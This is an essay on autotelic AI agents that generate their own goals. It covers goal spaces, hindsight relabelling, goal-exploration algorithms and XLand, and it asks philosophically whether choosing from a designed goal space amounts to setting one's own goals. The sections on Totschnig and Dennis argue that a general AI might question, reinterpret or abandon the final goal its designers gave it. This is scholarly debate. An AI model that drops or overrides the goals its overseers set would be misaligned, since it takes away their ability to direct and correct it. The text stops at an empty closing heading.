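# Do Goal-Generating AI Agents Set Their Own Goals or Choose from a Designed Goal Space?

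## Goals, goal spaces and agents that choose their own targets

An autotelic agent is an artificial agent that selects its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Research on such agents began in developmental robotics, which models learning machines on child development, and later work rebuilt them with deep neural networks. Researchers hope to build a machine that learns many skills without anyone listing them in advance, as children do when they play.

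Every goal-generating agent draws its targets from a goal space, the set of goals that its representation allows it to adopt. An engineer may have fixed that space, the agent may have learned it from experience, or the space may include any sentence or computer program. Whether the agent sets its own goals or only chooses among goals someone else defined depends a good deal on how these parts, most of which come from reinforcement learning, fit together.

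### Reinforcement learning, with one goal and with many

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the world is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of objects on a table. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number for that step. A policy maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) points out that the agent traditionally receives rewards but has no access to the function that computes them.

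A single reward function gives the agent a single goal. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning uses a family of reward functions, one for each goal, and the policy takes the current goal as an input alongside the state. An agent with one neural network can then push a box to the left corner in one episode and to the right corner in the next, but somebody still has to choose the corner. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most methods of this kind still use pre-specified goals, and only some recent ones have agents generate their own.

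### A goal as a pair

Elliot and Fryer complained in 2008 that psychologists had long used the word "goal" without defining it. *On Having a Goal* reproduces their definition of a goal as a "cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism has committed itself to approaching or avoiding. The representation is of something possible that has not happened yet, and it causally influences what the organism does now. A reflex does not involve a goal, because it is a direct response to a present stimulus.

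Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), that a program can store. The goal embedding, z, is a compact code for what the agent is to achieve, and the goal-achievement function, R, scores how far the agent has achieved it. The embedding can be a position, an image, a sentence, an entry in a list of objectives, or a set of weights that balances several objectives.

In one example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper is at a table that holds a ball and some blocks. Its goals are target positions for the ball. The embedding z consists of the target's three spatial coordinates, and R returns 0 when the ball is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. These figures match a set of simulated tasks that Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released for research in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, in which an arm pushes, slides or lifts an object to a target. The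 agent in those tasks receives its target from outside, whereas the arm in this example picks its own.

A goal depends on both the coordinates and the function R. If an engineer flips R so that it returns −1 when the ball is near the point and 0 everywhere else, the same three coordinates mean "keep the ball away from here". Whoever writes R therefore decides which goal the coordinates represent.

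The arm's target meets most of the psychological definition of a goal. The coordinates represent a state that has not yet been reached, and they affect what the arm does, since different coordinates produce different movements. The commitment part of the definition fits less well, because a committed person could have given up the goal, whereas the program usually keeps the target fixed until the episode ends and gives the arm no way to drop it.

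### Space, support, sampler and criterion

The arm's goal space is the set of all points in three-dimensional space, which is how Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) defined it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* when they trained an arm on tasks of this kind. This space includes points under the floor and far beyond the arm's reach, but no training run uses those as goals. The support is the part of the space from which the agent can actually draw a goal at a given time. For the arm, it might be the table top and half a metre of air above it.

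Colas and colleagues use "support" and "goal space" for the same thing, but the two are worth distinguishing because in some systems the support consists of outcomes the agent has already encountered, so it grows with experience. A robot arm in such a system might begin with targets near its gripper and later add the far edge of the table. It would then have more goals to choose from, but they would all still be positions for the ball.

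The goal sampler picks the next goal from the support, and the selection criterion determines which goals it favors. The simplest sampler draws uniformly at random. *MAGELLAN* (2025) lists the main alternatives researchers have tried, which favor goals of intermediate difficulty, goals that are novel or uncertain, or goals on which the agent is making learning progress, meaning that its competence has recently changed.

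These criteria can favour different goals. For example, the arm might always succeed at the centre of the table, have improved from 30% to 50% near the left edge, and have never got the ball onto a high shelf. A sampler based on learning progress will choose the left edge. One based on novelty may keep choosing the shelf, because the ball has never been there. One based on intermediate difficulty will also choose the left edge, but it will keep doing so even if the table's random wobble holds success there at 50% and makes further practice useless.

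### The loop

Colas and colleagues give a short general algorithm for autotelic agents, which works as follows for the arm.

1. The agent observes the starting state: where the gripper, the ball and the blocks are.
2. The sampler draws a goal, say a point 40 cm to the left of the ball.
3. The policy acts on that goal until the episode ends, and the agent stores each step in memory.
4. The agent takes a batch of stored steps and relabels them, which means that it replaces the goals it was pursuing with other goals.
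5. The goal-achievement function scores the batch.
6. The agent updates its policy from the scores. More ambitious systems also update the goal representation, the goal-achievement function and the sampler at this point.

The least obvious step is relabelling, which replaces the original goal of an attempt with the outcome it reached. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, even though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Similarly, if the arm tries to move a ball 40 cm to the left and the ball stops after 15 cm, every step of the attempt earns a reward of −1. If the target is changed to the place where the ball stopped, the attempt becomes a successful example of moving a ball there.

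Relabelling can improve performance a lot. In one of their experiments, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, and it got no sign of success until the whole string matched. A standard algorithm could solve this for strings of up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling could solve it for 50.

The trick needs a reward function, R, that the learner can call on any past state with any goal. Plappert and colleagues exposed the reward function in their tasks for this purpose. In this field, an agent "rewards itself" in the literal sense that it runs R on its own experience, whereas a traditional learner receives its reward from outside. R may still have been written by someone else. For the arm, an engineer wrote it, including the 5 cm tolerance.

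Relabelling also keeps the agent inside its goal space. It uses a fixed rule that maps each state to a goal that the state satisfies. For the arm, that goal is the ball's position. If the arm accidentally knocks three blocks into a pile, the rule still records only where the ball was, so the pile does not become a goal.

### What the arm can and cannot aim at

The space contains many possible goals for the arm. It can aim to leave the ball anywhere on the table or hold it in mid-air. It can also aim at places beyond its reach. One task that Plappert and colleagues built requires the arm to hit a puck so that it slides to a distant target and stops there. The arm can even aim at points where it will never get the ball, because the space can include goals that are not achievable.

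The arm cannot have a tower of blocks as its goal, however long it trains or however good its sampler is, because no coordinate in z refers to a block and R does not depend on blocks. An engineer could enlarge z to hold the position of every block, which would let the arm aim at a particular tower in a particular place, but not at the general goal of building a tower anywhere. The engineer could also add stacking by hand. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an arm facing two cubes in which "stack cube 1 over cube 2" is a separate module of goals, next to the modules for moving a cube to a target position.

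The arm may still build a tower as a means to another goal. Suppose the target is 20 cm above the table, and resting the ball on a stack of blocks is easier for the arm than holding it up. R would give the same reward for any other way of keeping the ball there.

The same thing happened in a real system. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, trained an agent called CARL on Lenia, a simulated grid of cells in which lifelike patterns form and drift. CARL's goals specify the total "mass" the grid should hold, and many also penalize each intervention. A pattern that sustains itself needs no further interventions, so the agent learned to create solitons, compact patterns that persist when left alone. None of the goals in its space refers to solitons. The researchers wanted solitons and chose a goal space in which pursuing simpler goals would produce them.

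A rhythm lies outside the arm's goal space for a different reason. Tapping the ball on the table in waltz time is a pattern across many moments, and R evaluates one state at a time. Colas and colleagues report that every reinforcement-learning method in their survey had this limit, which excludes even "jump twice" as a goal. They suggest adding a record of the past to the state or giving the reward function a memory, but either change means redesigning the goal space.

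A game with rules is harder still, because rules forbid some ways of getting the result. "Get the ball to the far corner" and "get the ball to the far corner without touching a block" end with the ball in the same place, so the arm's R is the same for both.

These limits come from the arm's representation, and other machines do not share them. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen agents, all running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent had thirty hours and no task, only a file that described it as curious and easily bored. Agents stacked cubes into towers. One arranged ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. Another decided to circle a monument by hopping along eight cubes without touching the ground. A third checked its record of fifty juggling cycles, found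 that the cycles had been too fast for real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

An agent that can express goals in English can add a tower or a rule with a single sentence. By contrast, Cloos and colleagues argue that in earlier self-directed methods an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress, which is true of the arm.

### How much "autotelic" claims

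Whether the arm is autotelic depends on which of two definitions from Colas and colleagues is used. Their abstract reserves the word for agents that "can learn to represent, generate, select and solve their own problems", which excludes the arm because it learned neither its representation of goals nor its way of scoring them. Later, they apply the word to any system in which the agent selects its own goals, even if engineers have pre-defined the representation, the support and the reward function, and this definition includes the arm. They treat the difference as one of degree, with a system becoming more advanced as it learns more of these parts for itself, and they note that few systems learn them all. They also concede that sampling from a pre-defined, bounded space "falls short" of the open-ended learning the field seeks.

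The weaker standard is very easy to meet. Agent57, a program that plays video games, starts each episode by selecting a number that sets the balance between reward from the game and reward for exploring. Its developers did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues propose treating the number as a goal embedding and the selecting mechanism as part of the agent, which would make Agent57 autotelic.

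The same reasoning applies to the arm that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained. Their program drew a random target at the start of each episode. If we count that step as part of the agent instead of the environment, the arm goes from being given its goals to choosing them, although its movements are the same. It is hard to believe that reclassifying a step could give an agent goals of its own.

Other papers set a stricter standard for calling an agent autotelic. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) equates being autotelic with autonomy, meaning the ability to set one's own goals and to learn to achieve them from one's own learning signals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) applies the word to agents that can learn to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals, and calls building them a major open challenge. Building an agent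 that is autotelic in the weak sense would hardly be a challenge, since choosing goals with a random-number generator is enough.

The weak sense is nonetheless in current use. Cvjetko and colleagues describe CARL as an agent that "autonomously self-generates" its goals. In the soliton experiments, each goal combines a target mass between 0 and 200, a cost per action between 0 and 0.2, and one of 85 hand-selected rules for how the grid evolves. The program draws the combination uniformly at random and computes the reward with a formula the researchers wrote. This doesn't count against CARL as a tool for discovery, but it does mean that calling a system "autotelic" leaves open how much of the goal came from the system.

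The arm picks a point, moves the ball there and rewards itself for doing so. An engineer decided that its goals would be positions for the ball and that getting the ball within 5 cm would count as success. Has the arm set its own goal, or only chosen one from the range the engineer defined?

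## Is choosing from given options the same as setting a goal?

The sceptical argument denies that the arm sets its own goals. It applies to any agent with a designed goal space:

1. Every goal the agent can adopt lies in a space that its designer fixed.
2. Whoever only selects among options that someone else fixed does not set their own goals.
3. So the agent does not set its own goals.

Premise 1 would be false of an agent that adopted even one goal outside the space its designer fixed, or that changed the space itself. This would happen if the arm aimed to build a tower of blocks, for example. Premise 2 applies to all choosers, including people, so one clear case of a person who only selects from someone else's options and still sets their own goal would refute it. Refuting either premise would remove one reason to deny that the agent sets its own goals, but it would not show that the agent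 does set them.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how engineers built the agent. We can test premise 2 on ordinary examples, but first we need a clearer account of what setting one's own goals would involve.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates without human guidance. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, which decides for itself what to do in traffic, although someone else decided that it should drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. Philosophers usually mean that an agent also decides its own goal or principle of action, which Kant described as giving "oneself the law." Totschnig calls this full autonomy. An agent would have it if, for instance, it decided by itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

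Some computer scientists also use the stronger sense. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reserve the highest of their three levels of autonomy for systems that can develop their own objectives. They think nobody should build such systems.

The arm has engineering autonomy, because nobody steers the gripper. It also picks its own target, whereas a passenger tells the car where to go, but a similar case in one of Totschnig's footnotes suggests that this may not be a step towards self-government. Witkowski and Stathis had required an autonomous agent to set its own agenda of goals, but they gave their agent a fixed preference ordering that determined which goals it would take up. Totschnig therefore treats those goals as subordinate to the ordering. By the same reasoning, if the arm's sampler always favours learning progress, picking a target 40 cm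 to the left is a bit like the car turning left to reach the destination it was given.

### Could a machine change its final goal?

Totschnig reports that most writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, think a rational machine could never govern itself in the full sense. He calls their reasoning the finality argument. A rational agent evaluates every possible action, including changing its final goal, by how well the action serves that goal. If a machine whose final goal is to make paper clips gave up that goal, it would make fewer paper clips, so it will judge the change to be bad and not make it. A higher goal could not justify the change either, because by definition no goal is higher than the final one. If this argument is right, a larger goal space makes no difference to self-government, because the agent would still choose from it to serve a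 final goal that it was given and will never change.

People seem to be a counterexample to the finality argument, since they sometimes abandon a political cause for their family, or the other way round. Defenders of the argument reply that such people never had a single final goal, only a jumble of instincts and social influences left by evolution. Never reconsidering a goal also seems unintelligent, but Bostrom replies that a machine need not share human views about what is sensible. Totschnig grants that both replies have some force. He mainly objects to the argument's assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. He thinks the two are connected in two ways.

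An agent's understanding of the world affects what its goal means. Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paper clips has used up all the paper in the world, along with all the people who could clip it. It would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire that nobody can ever use is still a paper clip. If it decides that the wire isn't, it has a reason not to turn the universe into bent wire. More precise wording does not remove the problem. The definition of a metre depends on light, vacuum and the second, and those terms depend on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. Totschnig compares this to receiving a goal today that mentions phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. We would have to decide whether to follow the goal as its writers understood it or work out what they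 would have wanted had they known modern chemistry. A machine that keeps learning would face similar decisions, and Totschnig considers a machine that makes them fully autonomous for all practical purposes.

Totschnig's other argument is that a machine with general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only because of some value it serves. The machine would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it, given the values it recognized. He considers this argument incontrovertible, but it needs the further premise that judging a goal baseless would make the machine drop it. A machine could understand what people mean by a valid goal, conclude that its own goal is arbitrary and keep pursuing it, if nothing in its design connects that conclusion to what it does.

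Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher who discussed the paper on a research ethics blog, suspects that projecting a human self-image onto future AI has become a norm in this debate. His suspicion applies more to the argument about validity than to the one about meaning. The argument about validity assumes that a machine would care about justification as people do. The argument about meaning is less vulnerable because any learning system must somehow interpret a vague description to apply it to new cases.

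The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, rejects the finality argument for a more practical reason. An agent can reliably avoid changing its goal only if it can predict perfectly which actions would change it. No agent can do this, so it might change its goal by mistake. That would hardly be self-government, just as it wouldn't be if a head injury changed someone's ambitions. But Dennis adds that systems that settle for a good enough action, or weigh risk as well as expected reward, might sometimes change their goals deliberately.

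Dennis also doubts that self-government requires a changeable final goal. She imagines an agent whose fixed highest goal is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until it judges that the world has enough, then turns to something more useful. Totschnig would presumably deny that this agent is fully autonomous, but Dennis thinks many people would call it that, and that philosophers have not settled the meaning of "autonomous" firmly enough to rule this out. Like the arm, her agent has a fixed standard and changing goals, but it has to work out what would serve humanity, while the arm only has to compare success rates.

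### Picking and choosing

A diner orders the fish from a menu of twelve dishes. The restaurant chose the dishes, so premise 2 seems to imply that she did not set the goal of eating the fish.

How the diner came to order the fish may matter. *Picking and Choosing*, by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of taking one option from several. By the definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when which option they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". The diner chooses if she orders the fish because she likes it better than the lamb. People pick when they have no such preference. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical candies from which you may take only one. You would rather have a candy than none, but you have no reason to take any particular one.

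*Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) describes three situations in which Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought it rational to pick. A shopper takes one of several identical cans of pickles. A contestant opens one of two identical doors, knowing that only one hides a treasure. The outcome matters a great deal, but the contestant has no reason to prefer either door. A traveller books a hotel without comparing it to others because the comparison isn't worth the time.

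A random number generator that returns 7 from the numbers 1 to 10 resembles the person with the candies, since nothing favoured 7. But the person picks a candy because she wants one, while the generator has no use for a number. It would not be setting a goal even if it had ten billion numbers to draw from, or if no programmer had fixed the range. A boulder rolling down a mountain could stop in any of several gullies that nobody designed, but it has not set itself a goal. So an agent that isn't limited to options its designer fixed may still not set its own goals.

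If there is a good reason for an arm to draw its targets uniformly at random, such as practising evenly across the table, it is the engineer's reason. A diner who rolls a die to pick her meal has a reason of her own, perhaps that she is tired of deciding, and she can ignore the result if she dislikes it. A sampler based on learning progress comes closer to choosing, because its selection depends on differences between the goals. It is less clear whether these differences amount to a preference of the arm's, since they affect the selection only because an engineer wrote a rule that ranks goals by recent improvement.

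It would be too strict to require that people always choose their goals in this sense. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggested that picking may underlie "the very core of our being what we are". Ullmann-Margalit later used the term "opting" for decisions that transform the person who makes them, such as a gifted young person's decision whether to become a concert pianist or a physicist. The decision will change what the person values, so it is unclear whether their present or future values should settle it. According to Ben-Menahem, she concluded that people make their most fundamental choices without appeal to reasons. Ben-Menahem agrees that this often happens but denies that it has to, because people can judge their deepest commitments by their results, as many disillusioned communists did.

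Whoever is right, someone who commits to the piano without a decisive reason has surely set a goal. They can see the reasons for each life, know roughly what the commitment involves and may go on thinking about physics for decades. *The Act of Choice* likewise distinguishes choice from random picking even when people cannot judge which option is best, because people often use abilities when choosing that random picking does not require.

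### Making a vague goal specific

The diner may have sat down wanting only "a decent dinner" and realized while reading the menu that this meant something like her grandmother's fish soup. In that case, she has worked out part of her goal as well as how to achieve it.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can reason about goals in this way. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige, 2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational, "but our ends themselves can't". An end is whatever someone ultimately aims at. If instrumentalism is true, reasoning starts only once a person has some ends, and nobody reasons their way to a final one.

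Readers of Aristotle have often taken him to hold that we deliberate only about means. Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper *Deliberation is of Ends* contradicts this in its title. Henry Richardson's *Ends in deliberation* (2012) also argues that people can deliberate about ends, and explains how they do it using a relation he calls specification, in which one end makes another more definite. For example, someone who wants a worthwhile career might decide that this means nursing in a rural clinic. The nursing is what the career consists of, not a means to it in the way that a bus ride is a means of getting to the clinic.

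An instrumentalist could reply that when people make their ends more specific, they do so arbitrarily. Richardson already argues in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, that specification can be rational when the resulting ends fit together. For example, nursing in the country fits well with wanting to live near one's elderly parents there, unlike a career in deep-sea archaeology. If Richardson is right, a person can receive a vague goal from someone else and still decide much of its content.

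A composer who has to write a piece for a funeral works at a piano, which has only twelve notes in each octave, fixed by instrument makers long before she was born. Those twelve notes allow 12¹⁶, or about 185 quadrillion, sequences of sixteen notes. She decides that the piece should be a lament that breaks off before its last phrase, then looks for notes that will produce it, rather than going through all the sequences and selecting one.

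The composer doesn't refute premise 2, because that premise is about people whose options are the goals themselves. The twelve notes limit her means, and no piano maker listed the pieces she could aim to write. Her notes correspond to the arm's motor commands, which the engineer also limited, but the sceptic objects that the engineer limited the arm's possible goals as well.

Unlike the composer, the arm also cannot make its goals more specific. It cannot decide that a ball "at" the corner must touch both edges of the table, because the engineer's tolerance already defines "at". In the island experiment by Cloos and colleagues, by contrast, the agent decided what counted as juggling when it threw out its own juggling record.

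### Who fixed the options, and why

The political philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how a person's options bear on autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought of autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* lists the three conditions that Raz thought this requires: the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. The person does not have to create the options. For example, nobody could become a neuroscientist or a tennis player before other people had developed neuroscience and tennis.

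Raz illustrated the second condition with a man who has fallen into a pit and cannot get out. The man can decide some things, such as when to sleep, but all his options are trivial. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall uses the example to argue that bad luck can deprive people of autonomy even when nobody interferes with them. Wall also argues that more options are not always better, because variety and quality matter too and some options make things worse. The chance to hear the Sirens' song, for example, would have left Ulysses worse off.

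The arm has far more options than the diner. If its table is a metre square, the space up to half a metre above it contains infinitely many points, and even dividing that space into 5 cm cubes gives 4,000 options. But every option is a place to put the ball, so they don't vary much in kind.

Raz's conditions concern whether someone leads an autonomous life, but a person can have a goal of their own without meeting them. For example, a warden might permit only two hobbies, chess and gardening, because they keep prisoners quiet. One prisoner takes up gardening because he grew up on a farm and misses it. His life is not autonomous by Raz's standard, since he is coerced and has very few options. Gardening is still his own goal, and his reason for it is unrelated to the warden's.

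This looks like a counterexample to premise 2. A defender could object that the prisoner does more than select, because he also decides what to grow. But even if the warden dictated the crops and the layout, and the prisoner only ticked a box marked "gardening", he would still tick it for his own reason. Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands.

Now suppose that the prison needs vegetables, and that the warden has secretly spent months conditioning this prisoner to prefer gardening. The warden fixes the same two options, and the prisoner ticks the same box. But it is much harder to believe that he has set his own goal, because the warden produced his preference. Similarly, Wall thinks that a person with excellent mental capacities is subject to another's will if someone else secretly steers how he uses them.

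It is less clear that it matters who fixed the options. Suppose two men are in identical pits, one because he fell in by accident and the other because an enemy pushed him. Raz would see an important difference, because he thought the independence condition shows autonomy to be "in part a social ideal". *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that his account depends on relations between people even more than other readers have noticed. Wall thinks the difference between human interference and natural obstacles matters less to the value of a person's options than philosophers commonly claim. Wall's view seems the better guide to whose goals these are. The man who was pushed has a complaint against his enemy, and Premise 2 would count against only him. But if both men decide to stay awake and watch the stars, the decision belongs to one as much as to the other.

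### A narrower premise

The sceptic can narrow premise 2 to the claim that whoever chooses among options fixed by someone else, using a standard also fixed by someone else, does not set their own goals. The diner and the prisoner who misses the farm are no longer counterexamples, because they choose for their own reasons. The narrower premise still applies to the conditioned prisoner and to the arm, whose engineer wrote both the goal space and the selection criterion.

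This change makes the argument harder to refute, but the sceptic now has to prove premise 1 for the criterion as well as the space. People also get many of their standards from their parents and culture, so the sceptic has to explain why an upbringing differs from the warden's conditioning. The difference may be that people can later question what they were taught and reject some of it. Totschnig thinks a general AI could do the same with the goal it was given. If so, its later goals might be its own even though a designer supplied its first standard.

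The arm has no such ability. If an engineer extended its goal space to the whole room, it would have many more targets, but it would still rank them by a rule it cannot question.

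## Outcome spaces fixed by the designer

Some real systems fit premise 1 of the sceptical argument almost perfectly. The clearest examples come from intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes (IMGEPs), a family of algorithms in which an agent explores by setting itself one target after another, with no task given from outside. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) defines the family in general terms and tests several versions on tool use.

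### How the algorithm works

The tested version is population-based, which means it keeps a growing memory of attempts instead of training a single policy. Each entry pairs a movement's parameters with its outcome, recorded as a list of measurements. The agent repeats five steps.

1. It picks an object and draws a target outcome for it, such as a position for the tip of a stick.
2. It searches its memory for the attempt whose outcome came nearest to the target.
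3. It makes small random changes to the parameters of that attempt.
4. It runs the changed movement and measures what happened to every object.
5. It stores the new parameters and the new outcome.

Suppose the target for the stick's tip is the point (0.5, 0.8), and two earlier attempts left the tip at (0.4, 0.7) and (−0.3, 0.9). Those points are 0.14 and 0.81 away from the target, so the agent tries a variation of the first attempt. The goal-achievement function is the negative of this distance, R = −‖z − o‖, where z is the target and o is the outcome.

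Drawing targets at random works better than one might expect. Forestier and colleagues explain that the stored attempt nearest to a random target usually lies at the edge of what the agent has already done, and varying that attempt tends to extend the range. Measuring every object in step 4 also helps. If the agent aims to move its hand and accidentally knocks a stick, it stores an example of moving the stick.

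### Sticks, a pickaxe and two joysticks

Forestier and colleagues built three environments in which an agent could reach some objects only by using others. In a flat simulated world, an arm with a gripper could grab two sticks, one magnetic and one tipped with Velcro, and each stick could move one toy beyond the arm's reach. Eight other objects never moved, and a cat and a dog moved at random. In a scene from the video game Minecraft, the agent had ten seconds to get past water holes, pick up a pickaxe, break some diamond blocks and push the cart behind them. In the third environment, which was physical, a humanoid robot could reach two joysticks. One of them steered a toy robot that could push a tennis ball, and the ball's movements set off lights and sounds.

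The goal spaces were modular, meaning that each object had its own. The main agents chose objects on which they were making learning progress, then drew a random target for the chosen object. Forestier and colleagues compared them with agents that chose targets in other ways or had no targets at all. They divided each space of positions into a grid and counted the cells that each agent managed to reach. These are the median percentages for three of the objects:

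| How the agent chose targets | Magnetic stick | Pickaxe | Right joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No targets, random movements | 0 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Always the same hard object | 0 | 7 | 0.4 |
| One target covering all objects at once | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| A random object each time | 36 | 35 | 11 |
| Objects with learning progress | 61 | 45 | 18 |
| Objects in an order set by an engineer | 67 | 51 | 17 |

Agents that aimed only at the object the engineers cared about most (a toy, the cart or the ball) did little or no better than agents that moved at random. The Minecraft results suggest why. Random behaviour never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. Agents aiming at positions for themselves came across the pickaxe in about 10% of episodes, those aiming at positions for the pickaxe broke blocks in about 1%, and those aiming at the blocks moved the cart in about 8%. An agent that practises on every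 object will therefore get to the cart eventually, while one that aims only at the cart has no earlier skills to build on.

Forestier and colleagues also conclude that separate goal spaces for each object greatly improve exploration, because agents with a single combined space did much worse. For the simulated arm, this comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the agents with separate spaces had another advantage. They changed only the part of a movement that came after the target object began to move, so an agent that had learned to grab a stick could vary what it did with the stick without losing its grip. When the researchers removed this way of varying movements, the coverage of the stick by agents with separate spaces fell to 13%, close to the 11% for agents with the combined space.

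### What the agents found and what the engineers supplied

The agents discovered that they could use some objects to move others. The program treated a joystick, a hand and a ball in the same way, and nobody told the robot that moving the right joystick would move the toy. The agents also worked out their own order of learning. The robot typically made progress first with its hand, then the left joystick and then the right one, before it discovered the toy and the ball.

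The order is a less impressive discovery than the tool use. The engineers' own order worked about as well, and the environments allowed few alternatives, because an agent must find the pickaxe before it can break the blocks.

The engineers supplied everything that defined a goal by listing the objects and deciding how to measure each one. For the sticks, they recorded the position of the tip, the part that catches a toy. For the physical robot, they recorded where each object was at five moments during a movement, because the joysticks spring back when released. If they had recorded only final positions, as they did in Minecraft, nearly every attempt on a joystick would have had the same outcome, and "push the joystick to the left" would hardly have existed as a goal.

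In the paper's first version, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) state that the engineer provided the representation of the goal spaces. The later version describes the goal spaces as generated autonomously from what the agent senses, without expert knowledge. This is true in that the program applies one formula to every object and has no information about which objects are tools. But people chose the formula and the measurements, and Forestier and colleagues list the handcrafted goal spaces as a limitation.

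Premise 1 is therefore true of these agents, but it need not be true of every IMGEP. The general definition includes a step in which the agent updates its goal space from experience, which the tested version omits. The definition also lets a goal depend on a whole movement instead of a single state, and one of its examples of a measurement is the frequency of a movement. Such an arm could aim to tap a ball in waltz time if its measurements included that rhythm.

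### Does a very large goal space make a difference?

A designer can fix a much larger space than these. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that DeepMind trained in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. Goals in XLand are formulas built from predicates, simple statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "a player is holding a purple sphere" or "a black cube is on the blue floor." The available relations include near, on, seeing and holding, along with their negations.

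A goal consists of one or more options joined by "or", and each option consists of predicates joined by "and". For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else see an opponent who isn't holding the yellow one. The player earns a reward of 1 at every time step when the goal is met and 0 otherwise. In hide and seek, each player's goal is a single predicate: the seeker has to see the opponent, and the hider has to avoid being seen.

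XLand has about 200 predicates, and there are about 1.3 million ways to choose three of them. A goal with three options requires three such choices, so there are roughly 10¹⁸ possible formulas. Stooke and colleagues put the number of goals above 10¹⁸.

A separate process generated the agents' training tasks, filtered out those that were too easy or too hard, and gave each agent its goal, so the agents did not choose among these goals themselves. If we count that process as part of the agent, as Colas and colleagues did with Agent57, does the number of goals make it more plausible that the agent sets its own?

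Colas and colleagues group XLand with simple tasks such as moving blocks to target positions, and say that goals in all of them come only from a "pre-defined bounded space". This seems right, because someone can fix a set of options without looking at each one. A teacher who tells a child to name any whole number has fixed infinitely many options in one sentence. The arm with the ball also had infinitely many targets, while XLand has only finitely many formulas of this length. But XLand's goals are far more varied and include hiding, fetching and cooperating, so the number of goals is a poor guide even to how much choice an agent has.

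Longer formulas would not remove the boundary either. With no limit on length, they could express any goal that depends only on which of the 200 predicates are true at a given moment. But they could not express the goal of picking up a sphere and putting it down afterwards, because every predicate describes a single moment. They also could not express the goal of throwing the sphere as fast as possible, because no predicate describes speed.

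The size of XLand shows that a designer can fix a goal space without having thought of the goals in it. Nobody has considered most of XLand's formulas, just as nobody has considered most sequences of sixteen notes. If an agent combined predicates for a reason of its own, as a composer combines notes, we might give it some credit for the resulting goal. XLand's task generator instead kept or rejected formulas according to how difficult they were for the agent.

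In a smaller system, an agent gains goals while its goal space stays the same. Akakzia and Sigaud (2022), in *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks*, gave a robot arm five blocks and defined its goals by two relations, "close" and "above". Five blocks form 10 pairs that can be close and 20 ordered pairs in which one block can be above the other, so each goal is a list of 30 yes-or-no values. That allows about a billion (2³⁰) goals, of which about 75,000 are physically possible. The arm starts with no goals and adds each new arrangement it encounters.

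Unlike the arm with the ball, this arm can aim for a tower anywhere on the table. Once it happens to put one block on top of another, it can choose stacking as a goal. The arrangement is new to the arm and enlarges its support, but it was already in the goal space because Akakzia and Sigaud included "above" among the relations.

### Surprising behaviour and surprising goals

Agents with fixed goals can still surprise the people who built them. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes XLand agents that used objects to build ramps and to block an opponent's view. In unfamiliar games, some rearranged things until they reached a state that earned a reward. The researchers add that such behaviour often looked accidental, though it occurred consistently.

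The agents did not need new goals to produce these behaviors. In one test, agents found several ways to reach a purple pyramid, including building a ramp, but the researchers had written that goal by hand. Similarly, the humanoid robot learned to use tools by discovering that moving either the joystick or the ball could move the other, but its engineers had already made the positions of both into goals.

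If the designers could have written down the goal before the run, using only the measurements or predicates they had given the agent, then any surprise lies in how the agent achieved it. The island experiment by Cloos and colleagues produced both surprising methods and surprising goals. Some agents found an effective technique that the researchers did not know their own simulator allowed. The agents also had no list of goals to choose from. One threw its only ring into the ocean while testing how far it would fly, then decided to build a heart out of blocks as a memorial to it.

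### Where researchers still use fixed outcome spaces

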